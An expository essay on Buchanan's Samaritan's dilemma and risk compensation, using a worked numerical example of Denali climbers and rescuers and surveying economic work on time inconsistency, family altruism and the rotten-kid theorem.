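# The Samaritan's dilemma and risk compensation when a powerful rescuer is reliably present

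## How the prospect of rescue changes the choice to be careful

People who expect to be rescued have less reason to avoid danger, so a reliable rescuer may cause some of the accidents that then require rescue. The economist James Buchanan named this problem in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted in 2025), after the traveller in the biblical parable who stops to help a stranger. A rescuer here is any person, institution or machine that can prevent or reduce another's loss once danger has arisen, and the beneficiary is the person, firm or state that the rescuer would help. Versions of the problem arise in disaster aid, bank bailouts and military alliances, and the same reasoning applies to an AI that people know will step in to prevent disasters.

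National Park Service rangers run rescues on Denali (also called Mount McKinley) in Alaska, the highest peak in North America. In the Service's *Troubling Trends* (2021), the rangers described teams trying for the summit in one push from the camp at 14,000 feet, often with too little gear and no plan for what to do if the attempt went wrong. They thought these teams depended, psychologically if not technically, on the other expeditions around them and on the Service's infrastructure. They asked such climbers, "Would you attempt this strategy if you were entirely alone on this mountain?" To answer honestly, a climber has to compare what she would do with a rescuer nearby and what she would do without one.

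### The climber's choice

A precaution is a step taken beforehand, at some sacrifice, to make a loss less likely or smaller. A climber might spend extra days getting used to the altitude, carry a heavier pack, or give up a summit because the weather is turning. Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on the expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its chance. *Liability for accidents* (2008), in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, gives the standard model. Someone spends x on care, the chance of an accident p(x) falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected loss.

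The dictionary's examples are drivers who hit pedestrians and firms whose pollution reaches their neighbours. A climber on her own, by contrast, is the one who gets hurt if she is careless, so her private cost (what she bears herself) equals the total cost (what everyone bears together). When a rescuer bears some of that cost, her private cost is lower than the total.

Suppose an accident would be a loss of 100 to the climber, on a single scale that counts money, pain and lost fingers. The chance of an accident is 10% if she takes no care and 2% if she does, and taking care is itself a loss of 5. With no rescuer on the mountain, her expected loss is 10 if she is careless and 7 if she is careful (5 from taking care plus 2 from the remaining risk), so she takes care.

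If a rescuer reaches her after an accident and removes 90 of the 100, her expected loss is 1 if she is careless (10% of the remaining 10) and 5.2 if she is careful (the 5 that care costs, plus 2% of 10). She stops being careful, but she has not made a mistake or become a worse person. Care lowers the chance of an accident by eight percentage points, so spending 5 on it is worthwhile only if she stands to lose more than 62.5 in an accident. Any rescuer who removes more than 37.5 of the loss therefore makes carelessness the better choice for her.

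### What the rescue costs everyone

Rescue on a real mountain takes considerable effort and resources, which the discussion so far has left out. The Miami Herald's *Denali's toll*, published in June 2026, reported 17 search and rescue incidents and 23 evacuations on Denali since 26 May, five of them to recover bodies. Crews lifted several climbers off in a basket or on a line hung from a helicopter. Rescue also burdens people who never agreed to be rescuers. The rangers wrote in 2021 that exhausted climbers had ended up in other teams' tents, eating their food, and that some teams had lost their own chance at the summit looking after them. The worst cases put rescuers at physical risk.

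If each rescue costs R and the rescuer bears all of it, the combined cost to climber and rescuer is 1 + 0.1R when the climber is careless and 5.2 + 0.02R when she is careful. The rescuer's presence lowers the total cost only if this sum is below 7, the cost when there is no rescuer and the climber takes care.

When R is below 52.5, it is efficient for the climber to drop her precautions, in the sense that doing so lowers the total cost. With a rescuer present, an accident costs 10 + R in total, and spending 5 on precautions is worthwhile only when that sum exceeds 62.5, the same threshold as before.

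Between 52.5 and 60, her carelessness is wasteful because it costs the rescuer more than she saves by not taking care. But their combined cost is still under 7, so together they are better off than they would be without a rescuer.

When R is above 60, the climber and the rescuer together lose by the arrangement, although the climber still gains because her cost falls from 7 to 1. A rescuer that cares about the climber's losses as much as its own costs will still rescue her for any R up to 90, because once she is injured, spending R removes a loss of 90.

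| Cost of one rescue (R) | Rescuer present, climber careless | Rescuer present, climber careful | No rescuer, climber careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 7 |
| 55 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 7 |
| 80 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 7 |

At R = 80 a careful climber with a rescuer in reserve would still do slightly better than a careful climber alone, 6.8 against 7. The rescuer's presence does harm only because it changes what the climber does. She has no reason of her own to pick the better arrangement, because her share of the bill would go up from 1 to 5.2. (Charging her for the rescue would alter that sum, though it brings difficulties of its own.)

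In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a best response is the action that leaves someone best off given what the other party does. The climber's best response is to be careful if nobody will come and careless if somebody will. A dominant strategy is best whatever the other party does. The climber has none, but the rescuer does as long as R is below 90, because rescuing an injured climber is worth it however she was injured. In a Nash equilibrium, according to the encyclopedia entry *Game Theory*, each player's action is optimal given what that player believes about the others, and those beliefs are correct. Here the only equilibrium is a careless climber and a rescuer who comes, and neither can do better by changing course alone. At R = 80, the total cost of this equilibrium is 9.

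The condition that beliefs are correct matters a good deal on Denali. Rangers warned that "rescue is not guaranteed," since bad weather or a lack of resources often keeps them from going. The National Park Service's *Mount McKinley and Mount Foraker Climbing Permit Terms and Conditions* tell every party to expect to rescue itself. In the example, a climber drops her precautions once she thinks the chance of rescue is better than about 42%. If she takes rescue for granted but the true chance is 30%, her average loss is 7.3, compared with 7 if there were no rescuers. A rescuer that people overrate can therefore leave the beneficiary worse off, as well as the person who pays for the helicopter.

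### When more risk is a loss

At R = 30 the climber has five times as many accidents as she had without a rescuer, but the total cost has fallen from 7 to 4, so more risk-taking is not in itself a loss. Judging a rescuer requires asking whether behaviour changes, whether the change cancels the benefit of the help, and who pays. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Arguments about climate policy have conflated them. Some researchers oppose carbon removal and solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) because they think people who expect a technical rescue will cut their emissions less. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, replied that proving this effect does not settle whether to use these technologies. The effect may undo all of the benefit or only a little, and a government, unlike an insurer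 setting a price, can add other measures that push behaviour back. The effect may even be reversed. A sea wall might make people more relaxed about emissions, or it might remind them every day that the sea is rising. Reynolds (2015), in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation concern*, used the economics of substitutes to argue that when a new protection arrives, cutting back on an old one can leave people and the environment better off. The climber is likewise better off taking less care when R is below 52.5. Neither argument shows how large the effect is in any given case, which takes evidence.

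Health economists have tried to measure the benefits and harms of such changes in behaviour. They separate what people do before they know whether an accident or illness will happen from what they do afterwards. A climber who skips her acclimatisation is an example of the first, and an insured patient who chooses a more expensive treatment is an example of the second. In *The Risk Protection Value of Moral Hazard*, Acquatella and Marone (2025) studied the second kind. They imagined someone with an income of $100,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of cancer, who would gladly give up $1,000 when healthy to have $1 million when sick. With the million, she would buy immunotherapy for $500,000. Without it, she would settle for chemotherapy at $50,000. She wanted insurance precisely so that she could spend ten times as much on treatment if she became ill.

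When Acquatella and Marone simulated a population using published estimates of people's preferences, the changes in behaviour accounted on average for about 10% of the welfare that full insurance produced, while overuse of care took away about 5%. Stopping people from responding to their insurance would therefore have made them worse off. The same method of weighing the benefits of a change in behaviour against its harms applies to the climber, but the figures do not, because treating a tumour after it develops differs from skipping a precaution before an accident.

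Whether the change in behavior cancels the benefit of rescue also depends on what one counts. With a rescuer who removes 90 of the loss, accidents rise from 2 to 10 in every hundred climbs, but the expected harm left after rescue falls from 2 to 1. If rescue removes only half the loss, the climber still drops her precautions, because her expected harm and effort now total 5 without them and 6 with them. The harm left after rescue then rises from 2 to 5. It also rises with any other rescuer who removes more than 37.5 but less than 80 of the loss. The climber still prefers having the rescuer who removes half the loss, because her total falls from 7 to 5 as she saves more effort than she suffers in added harm.

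If the loss is a chance of death, this is close to what Clark and Lee (1997) argued in *Too Safe to Be Safe* about government rescue on Mount McKinley, that well-meant rescue can lead to more deaths than no rescue at all. They drew "rescue Laffer curves", named after the curve on which raising a tax rate past some point reduces revenue. Their argument rests on the difference between the short run, when climbers have hardly adjusted to the rescue service, and the long run, when they have. It shows how rescue could increase deaths, but establishing whether it did requires accident records.

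In the long run, the prospect of rescue can also bring new people to the mountain. Someone who values the climb at 4 would stay home if it cost them 7 but go if it cost them 1. If R is 20, the total cost, including the rescuer's share, is 3, so the trip is worth making. If R is 80, the total is 9, of which the rescuer pays 8, and the trip costs more than it is worth. Deaths per climber would not measure this added cost, because it comes from climbs that would not otherwise have happened.

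At R = 30, the climber is better off by 6 and the rescuer pays 3 on average. The rescuer, or the taxpayers who fund a rescue service, may well feel unfairly treated, but their complaint is about fairness, since the total cost has gone down. At R = 80, the rescuer pays 8 to give the climber the same benefit of 6, so the complaint is also about waste. The climber pays 1 in both cases, so she can't tell from her own costs which one she is in.

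Writers often use "Samaritan's dilemma", "moral hazard" and "risk compensation" as if they meant the same thing. "Moral hazard" has been a loose term from the start, and Jebari and colleagues quote a complaint from 1885 that it "involves rather a jumble of ideas than a definite perception". The Samaritan's dilemma arises because the rescuer prefers to help even when helping rewards a lack of effort. Moral hazard, as Arnott and Stiglitz describe it for insurance in *Moral hazard*, arises because the party bearing the loss cannot see how much care the other took. Risk compensation needs no second party, and covers any riskier behaviour in response to a measure that makes an activity safer, such as a climber choosing a steeper line because she has bought better crampons.

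## Buchanan's Samaritan's dilemma

*Altruism, Morality, and Economic Theory* (Phelps, 1975) collects nine papers that economists gave at a conference in March 1972, including Buchanan's essay. Self-interest was then the standard explanation of behavior in economics, and increasingly in the study of politics, but Buchanan worried that people had become too kind. *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* (Sescon, 2020) quotes his remark that "we may be simply too compassionate for our well-being". He described a range of social problems as symptoms of one disease, which he suspected was caused by what modern people want.

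In Buchanan's example, a Samaritan decides whether to give money and a beneficiary decides whether to work. Similarly, in a rescue, the rescuer decides whether to help and the person at risk decides whether to take precautions. Buchanan described two games, active and passive, which differ in how the Samaritan ranks the possible outcomes.

### The active game

In the active game the Samaritan has already made her wish to help known. Each player has two options, so there are four outcomes, and each player ranks them from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The Samaritan's number comes first.

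| | Beneficiary works | Beneficiary does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan does not help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs are ordinal, so they show only the order of preference. A payoff of 4 is better than a payoff of 2, but not necessarily twice as good.

If the beneficiary works, the Samaritan gets 4 by helping and 2 by refusing. If he does not work, she gets 3 by helping and 1 by refusing. Helping is therefore her dominant strategy. The beneficiary can work this out, so he expects help whatever he does and chooses not to work, which gives him 4 instead of 3. If he expected no help, he would work, because 2 is better than 1. The only equilibrium is the top right cell, where she helps and he does not work. Sescon points out that the order of moves makes no difference, because neither player can reach a better outcome by moving first.

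The Denali climber in the earlier example plays exactly this game when a rescue costs between 52.5 and 60. In that range, the combined cost is lowest when the climber is careful and rescue is available. It is higher when the climber is careless and rescue is available, higher still when the climber is careful without rescue, and highest when the climber is careless without rescue. This ranking matches Buchanan's, as does the climber's own.

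The Samaritan loses less in this game than the word "exploitation" suggests. She gets her second-best outcome, which is better for her than never helping anyone. She misses her best outcome, the top left cell, where she helps and the recipient also works.

### The passive game

In the passive game the Samaritan would rather keep her money if the beneficiary is working, and wants to help only if he is not. It is then up to the beneficiary to bring the help about. His own ranking stays as it was. Payoffs that fit this description are:

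| | Beneficiary works | Beneficiary does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Samaritan does not help | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Now the Samaritan has no dominant strategy. She does better to refuse help if the beneficiary works (4 against 3) and to help if he does not (2 against 1). He does better to stop working if she helps and to work if she refuses. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which she refuses and he works, which is her favourite outcome, and one in which she helps and he does not work, which is his favourite.

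Whoever moves first can get their preferred outcome. If the beneficiary has already stopped working, the Samaritan gets 2 by helping and 1 by refusing, so she helps and he gets his 4. He works, giving her a payoff of 4, if she has already irrevocably refused to help, because working then gives him 2 and not working gives him 1. Sescon likens the passive game to a ransom demand and to hawk-dove, a standard model of conflict in which each side wants the other to back down but a clash is worst for both.

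The climber's case becomes the passive game if help costs something even when nobody needs it. Suppose keeping a team on the mountain costs 0.5 per climber, and each rescue costs 80. If climbers are careful, the combined cost is 7 without the team and 7.3 with it. If they are careless, it is 10 without the team and 9.5 with it. The rescuer therefore prefers to keep a team there only when climbers are careless, so climbers can get a team by turning up unprepared.

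In most rescues, the beneficiary has the advantage of moving first, because precautions come before the danger and rescue comes after it. A climber, for example, has already skipped her acclimatisation by the time the rescuer has to decide whether to help. The rescuer can move first only by committing itself in advance.

### Strategic courage

Buchanan thought the Samaritan could escape the dilemma by refusing to help for a while, and he called the willingness to do so strategic courage. In the active game, her payoff drops from 3 to 1 when she stops helping and the beneficiary is still idle. When he sees that no help is coming, he goes to work, and her payoff rises to 2. She can then help again, which raises it to 4.

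In the active game, refusing help permanently would leave the Samaritan with a payoff of 2, which is worse than the 3 she received when the beneficiary was exploiting her. To gain anything, she has to resume helping, and he has to believe that she would stop again if he stopped working. In the passive game, refusal is enough because her preferred outcome is for him to work without help.

A 2021 essay in ProMarket, an online economics magazine, describes two ways in which Buchanan thought a Samaritan might bear the early pain. She might decide that the later benefit outweighs it. Or she might follow an "ethic of personal responsibility" and help only people who make an effort, because she thinks that is right, however painful it is at the time. Buchanan believed that his contemporaries, whom he called "soft", did neither. They weighed only the short-run consequences and gave help because they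 could not bear to watch someone suffer.

Buchanan had been making a similar complaint about students for some years. He spent the academic year 1968–69 at the University of California, Los Angeles, during a period of campus protest. In September 1970 he gave a paper on the crisis in higher education to the Mont Pelerin Society, an association of free-market thinkers. He wrote that students had become "child-men" who lived like parasites on other people's money, and that neither citizens nor politicians had the courage to cut off the funds. He blamed this partly on affluence, and he already connected it with the Samaritan's dilemma. The later essay extends the charge to modern society as a whole and again treats affluence as one cause among several.

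Buchanan's two games do not depend on whether people have grown softer, because they apply to any Samaritan who ranks the outcomes in the right order. The claim that people have grown softer is historical and would need evidence of how they behaved before. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* offers a little, from an association that governed poor relief in Chicago between the 1850s and the 1880s. The study concludes that private organisations can reduce the dilemma by adopting binding rules of their own. That fits Buchanan's belief that the problem is soluble, but evidence from one nineteenth-century charity can't show whether later charities grew softer.

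Buchanan's diagnosis may also be wrong because the people he called soft had weighed the costs correctly. Ordinal payoffs cannot settle this, since they only rank outcomes, but the numbers in the climber example can. With a rescue cost of 55, tolerating careless climbers costs 6.5 per climb. Suppose the rescuer refuses everyone for one season, and climbers become careful only at the end of it. The cost in that season is 10. If the rescuer then resumes rescues, but only for climbers who took care, the cost settles at 6.3. Refusing for a season therefore adds 3.5 to the cost and saves 0.2 in each later season, so the rescuer comes out ahead after eighteen seasons.

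With a rescue cost of 80, refusal raises the cost from 9 to 10 for one season and then lowers it to 6.8, so the rescuer recovers the loss by the end of the next season. But at that rescue cost the rescuer no longer has Buchanan's active ranking, because it would prefer a careful climber with no rescue to a careless one with rescue. At the rescue costs that do fit his ranking, recovering the loss takes more than five seasons. Affluence may also matter. If a richer society feels the cost of each rescue less, it gains less from teaching climbers to be careful, so what looks like a failure of will could be a reasonable response to cheaper help.

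These calculations assume that one season of refusal convinces everyone. Koboldt, in *Rational Samaritans, Strategic Moves, and Rule-Governed Behavior* (1995), studied what it takes to change an opponent's incentives in this way, in both single and repeated encounters. He also considered what happens when each side knows the other is rational, which weakens any threat that would be irrational for the Samaritan to carry out. Schmidtchen (1999), in *To Help or not to Help*, considered three escapes: punishing the beneficiary over repeated rounds, making the game a single encounter with sequential moves, and handing the decision to an agent. He concluded that only the agent works, because the dilemma is fundamentally a problem of time inconsistency, in which the policy that is best to announce is no longer best to carry out.

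### How altruism affects the dilemma

Dughera and Marciano point out in *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* (2023) that Buchanan made no assumption about the Samaritan's motives. When they added altruism to his model, they found that it did not produce the dilemma by itself.

Suppose a gift costs the Samaritan the same amount whether or not the beneficiary works, and she cares only about that cost and how well off he is. He is happiest with the gift and no work, so she should prefer that outcome too. Yet in the active game she ranks it below the outcome where he works. To account for this, Dughera and Marciano added a second quantity, her displeasure at helping someone who does not reciprocate.

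Buchanan's wider use of the idea also shows that affection for the beneficiary is not essential. According to ProMarket, he applied the same reasoning to an owner who tolerates theft because enforcing her rights would cost more than she loses. Even a rescuer with no feelings about reciprocity has a reason to prefer careful climbers, because careless ones in the example need rescuing five times as often.

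The working-paper version of the same study, *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* (2022), adds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show strategic courage. The climber example suggests why. Suppose a rescue costs 80 and the rescuer counts each unit of the climber's loss as *a* units of its own cost. The rescuer's loss is then *a* + 8 if it saves careless climbers, 5.2*a* + 1.6 if it saves careful ones, and 10*a* while it refuses careless ones.

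| Weight on the climber's loss (*a*) | Rescues careless climbers | Rescues careful climbers | Refuses careless climbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 15 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 20 |

At a weight of 1, refusing to rescue for a season lowers the rescuer's payoff by 1 that season and raises it by 2.2 in every later season. At a weight of 1.5, the loss is 5.5 and the later gain is only 0.1 per season, so the rescuer would need 55 seasons to break even. Greater concern for the climber makes refusal more painful, and it also makes the rescuer mind her carelessness less, because she benefits from being careless. At a weight of 2, the rescuer prefers her to be careless.

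The working paper also finds the dilemma to be evolutionarily stable, meaning that once this pattern of behaviour is common, the few who depart from it do worse, so their behaviour does not spread. In the active game, a Samaritan who turns away an idle beneficiary gets 1 while other Samaritans get 3, and a beneficiary who works gets 3 while other beneficiaries get 4. This supports Buchanan's fear that a society could settle into the pattern and stay there, though it gives no reason to think the society is worse off than it would be with no charity at all.

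### The contented helper

One reply to Buchanan, illustrated by the rescuer with a weight of 2, is that a helper who is content with the outcome has no dilemma. According to ProMarket, Buchanan's Samaritan helps in order to change the beneficiary's behaviour. She gets no pleasure from giving (what economists call a warm glow) or from seeing him better off. If she got enough pleasure from either, his idleness would no longer trouble her.

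Marciano (2014), in *Exploitation, Mutual Advantage and The Myth of the Samaritan's Dilemma*, went further and argued that Samaritans gain from the arrangement and so have an interest in encouraging parasitism. He showed that the equilibrium is Pareto superior, meaning that at least one person is better off than under the alternative and nobody is worse off. Buchanan's own payoffs support this if the alternative is no help. The equilibrium gives the Samaritan 3 and the beneficiary 4, while refusal gives each of them at most 2. Moving from the equilibrium to the outcome where the beneficiary works would make the Samaritan better off but the beneficiary worse off.

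The Samaritan's dilemma differs from the prisoners' dilemma, in which two people who each follow their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *Altruism, predation and the Samaritan's dilemma* (2020) finds that "exploited" Samaritans can have higher well-being than players in a prisoners' dilemma.

Buchanan knew that these pleasures would remove the dilemma and deliberately left them out. According to ProMarket, he objected to the asymmetry in which one person makes an effort and the other lives off it. That asymmetry remains even if the Samaritan is content. But his objection is a moral view about what people owe each other, and the payoffs don't support it. If both people are happy, someone who cares only about their well-being has no reason to change the arrangement.

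The reply is convincing as long as the helper provides the help from her own resources. It is much weaker when one person is content and another bears the burden, as when an official feels good about a rescue that taxpayers fund, or when a team uses up another climber's tent and food. The reply also doesn't cover a beneficiary whose choices harm him later. Economists now mostly use Buchanan's phrase for this second problem, in which recipients lose their self-reliance and need more and more aid. A Samaritan who cares about the beneficiary's future can be unhappy with the arrangement even while the beneficiary enjoys it.

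### Help that replaces effort and help that makes it worthwhile

In both of Buchanan's games, the beneficiary works less when he gets help. Sescon questioned whether this is always true. Help is a substitute for effort when it makes effort less worthwhile, and a complement when it makes effort more worthwhile.

A rescue helicopter can make a climber less careful about altitude and more careful about communications, because it is a substitute for acclimatisation and a complement to a radio. It is a substitute for acclimatisation because getting used to the altitude and being flown off the mountain are two ways of limiting the same harm. To see why it is a complement to a radio, suppose that the weight and trouble of carrying one amount to a loss of 1, and that the crew can find only people who call. If there is no helicopter, the climber has nobody to call and leaves the radio behind. If there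 is a helicopter, the radio cuts a careless climber's expected loss from 10 to 1, so she takes it.

Sescon paired three kinds of helper with four kinds of beneficiary to see how often the dilemma arises. The table gives the equilibrium in each of the twelve cases.

| | Works only if helped | Works only if not helped | Always works | Never works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always helps | Help, work | Help, no work (active dilemma) | Help, work | Help, no work |
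| Helps only those who work | Either help and work, or neither | None | Help, work | No help, no work |
| Helps only those who do not work | None | Either no help and work, or help and no work (passive dilemma) | No help, work | Help, no work |

The dilemma appears in only two of the twelve cases, and in both the beneficiary treats help as a substitute. This proportion does not measure how common the dilemma is in life, because the cases are logical possibilities and some may be rare.

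In two cells on the right of the table, the helper gives and the beneficiary does nothing, just as in the dilemma. Sescon leaves them out because this beneficiary would not work even without help, so the help has not changed his conduct and he is not exploiting anyone. Likewise, a careless climber whom the rangers have to rescue is not by herself evidence of a dilemma, because she may have been just as careless with no rangers on the mountain.

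A different problem arises in the first column, where the helper gives only to those who work and the beneficiary works only if helped. Both would like to end up with help and work, but each will hold back if they expect the other to. Climbers may not carry radios if they doubt that anyone is listening, and a rescue service may not keep a team ready for climbers who cannot call it. They need confidence in each other, and a Samaritan who withheld help to teach a lesson would give the beneficiary a reason not to work, which is the result she wanted to avoid.

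Whether help replaces the recipient's own work can depend on how much is given. Sescon imagines a farming family that works four hours a day and still does not have enough to eat. If food aid exactly covers the shortfall, they keep working four hours. If it exceeds the shortfall, they might cut back to two. A small tractor with training could raise their day to eight hours if they have spare land to farm. Without the land, they might rent the tractor out and work less. A donor who moves first and knows the family's situation can therefore choose an amount and kind of aid that does not discourage work. But if the family expects the donor to top up the aid later, they may cut their hours anyway.

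Sescon then looked for the two effects in 2003 Philippine survey data covering 40,551 workers. Among workers whose households worked fewer than 24 hours a week per person, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of income from gifts and remittances was associated with about 22 minutes less work a week. The decrease was about 16 minutes at 24 to 40 hours and under four minutes at 40 to 56 hours. Above 56 hours, the same rise was associated with about half an hour more work.

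He read the first three results as signs of the Samaritan's dilemma and the last as an exception among unusually hard workers. The data do not support that conclusion so firmly. As he acknowledged, relatives may send more money to people who cannot find enough work, in which case short hours lead to the gifts. He also grouped people by hours worked, the outcome he was trying to explain, which can distort the estimates. The survey also recorded no hours for people without jobs, including anyone who had stopped working because of gifts.

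## Threats that will not be carried out and conduct that cannot be observed

Suppose the rescuers on Denali announced that they would come only for climbers who had taken care. This would end the dilemma if climbers believed it, but the rescuers may be unwilling to leave an injured climber there even when they know she was careless, so nobody will believe the threat. This problem is called time inconsistency. Alternatively, the rescuers may be willing to leave her but unable to tell whether she was careless or unlucky, which is a case of moral hazard.

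### The flood plain

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, imagined a government that would rather nobody built houses in a flood plain but would pay for costly flood defences if houses stood there. If people knew the government would never build dams and levees, they would live somewhere else. But they know it will build them once the houses are there, so they build the houses, and army engineers then build the dams and levees.

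Suppose each of 100 families would gain 0.2 by living near the river but lose an average of 0.5 to floods. A levee that stops the floods would cost taxpayers 30. Once all the families have moved in, the levee would prevent losses of 50, so the government is right to build it. But the families gain only 20 in total, so the country ends up 10 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. One family could not have caused this alone, because the levee is worth its cost only if it protects more than 60 families. This is why the home-builder in Kydland and Prescott's example thinks about what the government will do if "he and others" build.

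Kydland and Prescott called a policy consistent if it is the best choice at each date, given what people have already done and that the government will choose later policies the same way. The word can mislead, because the consistent policy ends with houses behind a levee. The best plan is never to build a levee, but it is inconsistent because a government that adopted it would want to drop it as soon as the houses were up.

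Their two-period version shows what goes wrong. Let π₂ be the government's later policy, x₁ and x₂ people's earlier and later decisions, and S the objective that everyone agrees on. A government that waits until the later date chooses π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could fix the whole plan in advance would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

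The term is the effect of the expected policy on people's early decisions, multiplied by the effect of those decisions on the objective. By the later date people have already made those decisions (x₁), so the government leaves the term out. The two policies are the same only if people's early decisions do not respond to the policy they expect, or if their response does not affect the objective.

Kydland and Prescott stressed that the government in this example takes all the future effects of each decision into account. However, it cannot make its successors consider how people's expectations of their policies affect what people do now. Patents raise the same problem, even though no one needs rescuing. Once an invention exists, it is best to let everyone use it freely, but inventors who expected that would invest less in inventing. Buchanan suspected that modern people had become too compassionate,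 but a government that calculated without compassion would also build the levee.

### Solving the rescue game backwards

Backward induction is a way of solving a game by starting with the last decision and working towards the first. In the climber example with a rescue cost of 80, the rescuer makes the last decision, whether to fly to an injured climber, and will always fly. The climber foresees this and skips her precautions, which leaves her with an expected loss of 1.

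The rescuer could first announce that it will leave careless climbers on the mountain. If the climber believed this, carelessness would cost her 10 and care would still cost her 5.2, so she would take care, and the total cost would be 6.8 instead of 9. But the announcement does not change the costs in the last stage, so a climber who reasons backwards ignores it.

If a more expensive helicopter raised the cost of a rescue to 95, the rescuer would not spend that much to remove a loss of 90. The climber would know this and take care, and the total cost would fall from 9 to 7. A rescuer that counts the climber's losses as its own is therefore better off when rescue becomes too expensive to be worthwhile.

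The climber does not have to be certain that the rescuer will keep its word. If she thinks the chance that it will is q, her expected loss from carelessness is 1 + 9q, which exceeds 5.2 once q is above about 47%. People base such beliefs on what has happened before. *Rules vs. Discretion*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, notes that if a government has bailed out earlier flood victims, people may not believe its promise that it won't do so again.

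### Parents who cannot refuse their children

Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, found the same problem between parties who care about some of the same things, such as relatives, or a welfare office and its client. One party can exploit the other's concern by presenting it with an accomplished fact. Perozek (2005), in *Escaping the Samaritan's Dilemma*, quotes their definition of a free-rider as someone who gets others to contribute more to his welfare than they would have chosen if they could have committed themselves in advance.

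Suppose a child has 100 dollars now and nothing later, and his parent will have 100 dollars later. Money earns no interest. Each person's utility in a period is the logarithm of their consumption, so an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. The parent cares about the child's utility as much as her own, so she will later share her money to make their consumption equal. If he has saved *s*, each of them gets (100 + *s*)/2, so he keeps only half of every dollar he saves. His best choice is to save nothing. He consumes 100 now, and he and his parent each consume 50 later.

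If the parent could fix her gift at 33.3 in advance, the child would save 33.3. He would then consume 66.7 in each period, and she would consume 66.7 in the later one, which is the outcome she likes best. The child prefers to consume 100 and then 50, but that is wasteful because he would be just as happy with 70.7 in each period, which would leave his parent 8.6 better off.

If the child saves 33.3, the parent will want to give him exactly 33.3, so she will keep that promise. But she can't credibly promise to give him no more than that if he has saved nothing.

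Bruce and Waldman (1990), in *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma*, modelled a family over two periods. Children may consume too much in the first period because this increases what their parents give them later. Perozek infers from their results that an altruist who cannot commit to future gifts always does worse than one who can. In her own simulation, the child chooses how much education to get rather than how much to save. When the parent could give only cash and could not commit, the child chose about 15% less education than was efficient.

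Lindbeck and Weibull suggested compulsory social security as a partial remedy. In the savings example, a law that made the child save 33.3 would give the parent her best outcome without requiring any resolve from her.

The result also depends on the order in which parent and child make their decisions. According to *Blast from the past* (Barczyk and Kredler, 2021), Lindbeck and Weibull found two possible equilibria when parent and child choose their savings simultaneously and the child is neither very rich nor very poor. In one, both expect the child to support himself later, and he saves a lot and is able to, while in the other, both expect the parent to help, and the child saves little and needs the help.

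Barczyk and Kredler then let the parent move first, and found that she may give the child just enough early on to make independence his best choice. He then saves more and consumes less than he would have without the gift. The gift has this effect because their model has only two periods. If the relationship had no end, he could spend the gift and come back for more, and she could not refuse him.

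The child in the savings example benefits from his parent's weakness, but Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that altruism can leave everyone worse off, and that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they hate to punish betrayal. Suppose a man and a woman are planning a climb that is worth 3 to each of them if both prepare. If he comes unprepared and she helps him up anyway, he gets 4 and she gets −2. A tougher partner would turn back, leaving them both with 0, so he would prepare and they would each get 3. But she could not bear to turn back, and he knows this. She knows that he would take advantage of it, so she stays at home and they both get 0.

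### Becker's rotten kid

In *A Theory of Social Interactions*, Becker (1974) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about families. According to his "rotten kid" theorem, if the head of a family cares enough about all the other members to give them money, even a selfish child will do what is best for the whole family.

Suppose the head always divides the family's income equally among three people. If a child gives up 10 of his own income to raise his sister's by 25, the family's income rises by 15 and his share rises by 5. If he instead takes 10 for himself at a cost of 25 to her, his share falls by 5. Even a child with no affection for his sister therefore has a reason to choose the action that raises the family's income.

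Becker noted that the family head's concern also insures everyone against disasters, since the whole family shares each member's loss. In his model this insurance does not make them careless, because the head shares the cost of precautions as well as the cost of accidents. Suppose the climber belongs to such a family, and that taking care costs 5 in money and reduces the expected financial loss by 8. She pays a third of the 5 and saves a third of the 8, so she still takes care. If a mountain rescuer instead bears nine-tenths of the accident's cost and none of the precaution's, she pays the full 5 to save herself only 0.8, so she has no financial reason to take care.

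*The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005) sets out the strong assumptions the theorem needs. There is only one consumption good, and the children care about nothing else. The head of the family wants everyone to have more of it when the family's income rises, and he is rich enough to give something to everyone. He gives after the others have acted. Bergstrom objects that the theorem fails once models "make slight concessions toward realism". For instance, if the children value leisure, one of them can get a bigger gift by taking too much leisure.

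Leisure is a problem because the head cannot redistribute it afterwards. The same is true of the money the child in the savings example has already spent, and of the tedious days a climber avoids by not acclimatising.

Becker did not discuss the order of moves. *Samaritan versus rotten kid* (Dijkstra, 2007) credits Jack Hirshleifer with using *King Lear* to point out that the order matters. Lear gave his kingdom to his daughters first and relied on their kindness afterwards, when he had nothing left to reward them with.

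Dijkstra worked out when each order of moves gives an altruist her best outcome. If she moves first, she gets it only when the beneficiary's action has no net effect on anyone else. He then bears all the consequences of what he does once her gift is settled, so he chooses well. If she moves last, she gets it only when he cannot change how much she must give up to make him slightly better off. The condition holds in Becker's family, where an extra dollar for the child always costs the parent a dollar. But in Buchanan's passive game, the beneficiary can lower that amount by working less. He is then poorer, so each dollar does him more good, and the Samaritan gives him more.

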